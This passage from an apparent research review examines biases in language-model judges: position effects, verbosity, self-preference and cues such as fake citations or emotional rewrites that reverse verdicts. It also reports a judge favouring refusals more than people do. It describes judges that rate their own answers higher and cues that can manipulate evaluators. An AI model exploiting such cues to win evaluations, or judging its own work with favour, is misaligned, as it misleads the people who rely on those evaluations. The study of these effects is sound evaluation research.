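With 600 pairs, Opus's 14-point gap between novelty and clarity is too large to be chance. A constant position effect could produce it if the proposals differed more in novelty than in clarity. Opus's ratings of the four programs partly fit this explanation. They spanned more than 800 points for novelty and effectiveness, and between 420 and 520 points for the other three criteria. But feasibility had the narrowest spread and still came third in consistency rather than last. The test is also partly circular, because inconsistent judgments pull the programs' ratings together.

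The evidence that bias varies with the task is clearer for software. *Bias in the Loop* tested judges on code generation, code repair and test writing, adding cues such as a claim that one answer had been refined. The direction of the effect differed between tasks, which a constant effect can't explain. The effects were also usually larger on hard items, though a constant effect would produce that too. Even without added cues, accuracy was higher when the correct answer came second.

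In tasks other than judging, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the order of options in multiple-choice questions and of documents in a prompt barely affected models that reason at length. Models with fewer than 32 billion parameters were much more affected. This fits the low order-bias figures for the judges of 2026, though choosing a correct option is a different task from comparing two good answers.

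### What reduces position bias

Telling a judge to ignore the order of the answers does little. The default MT-Bench prompt includes that instruction. When Zheng and colleagues used a shorter prompt that omitted both the instruction and the request for an explanation, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%. Adding three examples of good judgments raised it to 77.5% but made the prompt four times as expensive. The same change shifted GPT-3.5's bias from the first answer to the second.

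Running each comparison in both orders works better. In the weighted-sum model, averaging the two log-odds, q + b and q − b, leaves exactly q. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the decision models' probabilities over both orders, which took twice as many runs and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. The gain is small because order mainly affects the verdict on close pairs, and removing its influence doesn't make the judge better at telling those answers apart.

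MT-Bench's stricter rule requires an answer to win in both orders. With the 2023 figures, inconsistency would turn 14% of mathematics comparisons and 58% of writing comparisons into ties, so a writing question would decide a winner about half as often as a mathematics question. The rule prevents the order of the answers from deciding the winner, but when consistency varies by task, it also makes the result of a mixed benchmark depend more on mathematics and coding than the number of questions suggests.

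### Length as padding and length as content

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude each failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 on 8.7%. The judges could rate two identical answers as a tie, so the extra text caused the failures. In one example, the padded answer listed both steps of protein synthesis twice, and GPT-3.5 praised its "more comprehensive explanation".

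Judges from 2026 tend to mark padded answers down instead. CALM lengthens only the worse answer in a pair, so a judge that dislikes padding passes the test easily. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer, and all five 2026 judges and three of the eight decision models then counted as biased, meaning they changed at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce.

This may not be a mistake. Both answers in each of these pairs were meant to be correct and complete, and the better one was clearer and more coherent. Padding makes an answer less clear, so a judge could change its verdict because the better answer had become worse. Researchers could call the change a bias only if people confirmed that the padded answer was still better.

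In natural answers, the effect of length at first seems to depend on the task. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better out of eight. For simulated consultations, the difference was 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how many turns the judges saw. These estimates compare answers to the same question under the same judge, and adjust for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position. In Ma and colleagues' study of research proposals, the longer proposal won only 18.1% to 46.5% of the comparisons that had a winner. GPT-5.6 Sol was a judge in both studies.

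But the longest proposals came from the two programs that the judges rated lowest. ResearchAgent averaged 3,274 words and Chain of Ideas 2,175, compared with about 1,300 for InsightAgents and 931 for AI Scientist-v2. Those two programs may have lost for reasons unrelated to length. When Ma and colleagues looked only at InsightAgents and AI Scientist-v2, InsightAgents scored slightly better on topics where its proposal was longer relative to its rival's, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.21. So the judges still showed a weak preference for longer proposals when the same two writers were compared each time, as they in effect are in the medical study.

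The effect of length also depended on the criterion. With Opus as the judge, the longer proposal won 18.1% of decided comparisons on clarity and 41.5% on significance. A long proposal can be harder to follow without being less important, so this difference may have little to do with bias.

Extra length can be a merit or a fault, depending on what the user asked for. In the opening example of the MT-Bench paper, a user asks a multiple-choice question about US Federal Reserve policy and requests only the answer, so any explanation is a fault. The user then asks for three examples of how that policy affects daily life. GPT-4 preferred the reply that gave three explained examples, and most readers would agree. A judge that preferred a short first answer and a detailed second one would be following the user's requests.

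The medical result is ambiguous for the same reason. Completeness was one of the five criteria, and a longer answer has more room for a warning or an exception that a doctor needs. The doctors' review is unfinished, so nobody knows how much they would share the judges' preference for length. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some judges gave high scores to long clinical answers that other researchers had paired with unrelated questions. Useful extra content can't explain those scores.

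One remedy is to adjust scores for length. *FairJudge* (2026) gives Length-Controlled AlpacaEval as an example. The general method is to estimate how much length affects verdicts, then calculate what the score would be if the answers were equally long. Suppose a model's answers are twice as long as its rival's, and it wins 60% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41. If doubling the length adds 0.30 to the log-odds, the model's log-odds at equal length would be 0.11, a win rate of 53%.

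The adjustment removes the effect of length whether the extra text is padding or useful detail. If half of the 0.30 came from useful detail, the model's log-odds should have been 0.26, a win rate of 56%. Using one adjustment for every task makes this worse, because it subtracts too much on tasks where longer answers contain more of what the user needs and too little on tasks where they only repeat themselves. *Reliability without Validity* measures verbosity bias by the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and this measure also doesn't separate padding from useful detail.

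A controlled test would add the same number of words to an answer, once as repetition and once as relevant detail. A judge that rewards only the detail has no verbosity bias, even if it often prefers longer answers. If a judge also rewards repetition in essays but not in proofs, its verbosity bias depends on the task.

### A judge's preference for its own answers

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a good model's own answers may be better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate when it was the judge with its win rate when people judged. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge and Claude's was 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that their data couldn't settle whether models favour their own answers.

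When a model judge favours one developer's answers more than people do, the gap can reflect different standards as well as a bias towards the author. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't, one answer fulfilled a harmful or inappropriate request and the other refused it. GPT-5.1 favours such refusals more than people do, so some of the 12 points probably come from this preference, which would affect its verdict whoever had written the answer.

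Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how their eight models ranked the same answers to 620 clinical questions. For each answer, the measure is

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A positive value means that a model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. All the judges rank the same answer, so writing well doesn't in itself raise a model's value. The average was 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen3.8-27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). The published averages imply that Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

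The measure has a ceiling for judges whose answers other judges already rank highly. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.97, but the other judges placed its answers at about 2.0 on average, so it could hardly have scored above 1.0. Its 99.4% win rate for its own answers doesn't show bias, because the other judges also ranked its answers best. Raw marks can be even more misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less out of five than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, evidently because it marked strictly in general but was less strict with its own answers.

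The medical specialty hardly affected self-preference. The average ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, but differences this large would often arise by chance. The task format seems to have mattered more. When the models ranked simulated consultations instead of written answers, the average fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and Sol's fell to between 0.73 and 1.20. But the same preference moves an answer further up a list when the answers are closely matched than when they are far apart, so this drop doesn't show that authorship influenced the judges less.

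The judges favoured their own answers even when the answers didn't carry the models' names. When the researchers added the names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The cause is therefore probably something in the text, such as style, formatting or the choice of evidence. Another possible cause is that the model relies on the same beliefs when it writes and when it judges. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe, it will include that claim in its answer and then mark the claim correct. The comparison with other judges counts this as self-preference, and would do so even if the model were right and the other seven were wrong.

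### Removing style, and adding a label

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a task with no writing style to recognise. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Each model still had characteristic preferences, so a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

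Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, an advantage of 0.18 points remained across all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. Judges apparently don't favour their own choice of story material once quality is taken into account. In medicine they did favour their own prose, so self-preference may depend more on wording or factual belief than on taste.

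In a second experiment, the judges saw a label saying that a selection was their own or came from another language model. Each judge had previously given these selections about equal scores, and half of the labels were false. Scores averaged about 4.9 under the "own" label and 4.5 under the other, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

This seems to conflict with the medical study, where adding names slightly reduced self-preference, but the labels were different. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, while "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own. The medical judges also compared eight texts with one another, so they had more information than a judge scoring a single selection alone. The effect of a label may depend on the prompt's format and wording as much as on the task.

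### Self-preference on questions with known answers

Questions with known answers let us separate bias from merit. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its rival 60, and their errors are unrelated. Only the model is right on 32 questions, and only the rival is right on 12. A perfect judge with no bias would still choose the model's answer on 32 of these 44 questions, or 73%. If the model itself is the judge, we should look for bias in the 12 questions where its own answer is wrong.

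A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one isn't necessarily showing self-preference. It has already got the question wrong, so it will often fail to recognise the right answer. Suppose it picks its own wrong answer on 6 of 12 such questions. The researcher should then replace its answers with equally convincing wrong answers from a third model. If the judge still picks the wrong answer on 6, it is failing to recognise the right one. If it does so on only 2, the difference comes from authorship or something that goes with it, such as style.

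Chae and colleagues cite two studies that suggest much of judges' apparent bias towards their own answers has other explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Chen and colleagues cited earlier, found that stronger models favour their own answers more, but largely because those answers are objectively better. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer is better. If that holds generally, measured self-preference should be highest on hard questions, even when a judge's actual bias towards its own answers stays the same.

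Developers can avoid most self-preference by not having a model judge its own answers. Switching to a related model may not be enough. In the medical study, judges from one company ranked that company's two sets of answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, though this average includes each model's preference for its own answers. Rubrics don't seem to help much either, since self-preference in that study was about as strong with the rubric as without it.

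### Factual and open-ended material

Ye and colleagues used CALM to test six judges from 2023 and 2024 on a factual set and an open-ended set. The factual set contained mathematics and science questions. The open-ended set came from collections of preferred and rejected answers, and ranged from code to roleplay. They concluded that bias was stronger on the open-ended set. In line with the constant-effect explanation, they suggested that the factual answers differed more in quality, so the biases were less able to change the verdict.

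Their data don't support the comparison, because they tested each bias on only one of the two sets. They tested position, fake citations and claims about what most people preferred on open-ended material, and padding and emotional tone on factual material. A difference between the sets could therefore be a difference between the biases. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on the open-ended set when they saw the same prompt again. The next table gives the share of verdicts that each cue changed, after subtracting these chance changes as Lukassen and colleagues did.

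| Judge | Order (open-ended) | Fake citation (open-ended) | Padding (factual) | Emotional tone (factual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34% | 24% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4% | 1% | 8% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 14% | 2% | 30% |
| GLM-4 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 5% | 5% | 34% |
| Qwen2-72B | 14% | 13% | 11% | 34% |

For five of the six judges, emotional tone on factual material had the largest effect of the four. So the kind of material doesn't determine how vulnerable a judge is. A proper comparison of factual and open-ended tasks would add the same cue to both.

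Results from the decision models better support the explanation based on quality gaps. These models give probabilities that show how close each verdict was before the cue was added. Lukassen and colleagues found that cues reversed 30% of the verdicts a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The odds of a reversal halved with each additional 0.1 of probability. Most cues seem to act like a small, constant push that changes the verdict only when the answers are close.

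Two cues, an emotional tone and a fake citation, reversed even confident verdicts when either was added to the better answer. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. For the language-model judges, the particular prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in which verdicts changed, so some rewrites misled almost every judge and others almost none. The rewrites that misled them may also have made the answers less clear. If so, the judges were responding partly to a real loss of quality, and human readers would have to judge the same answers to determine how much.
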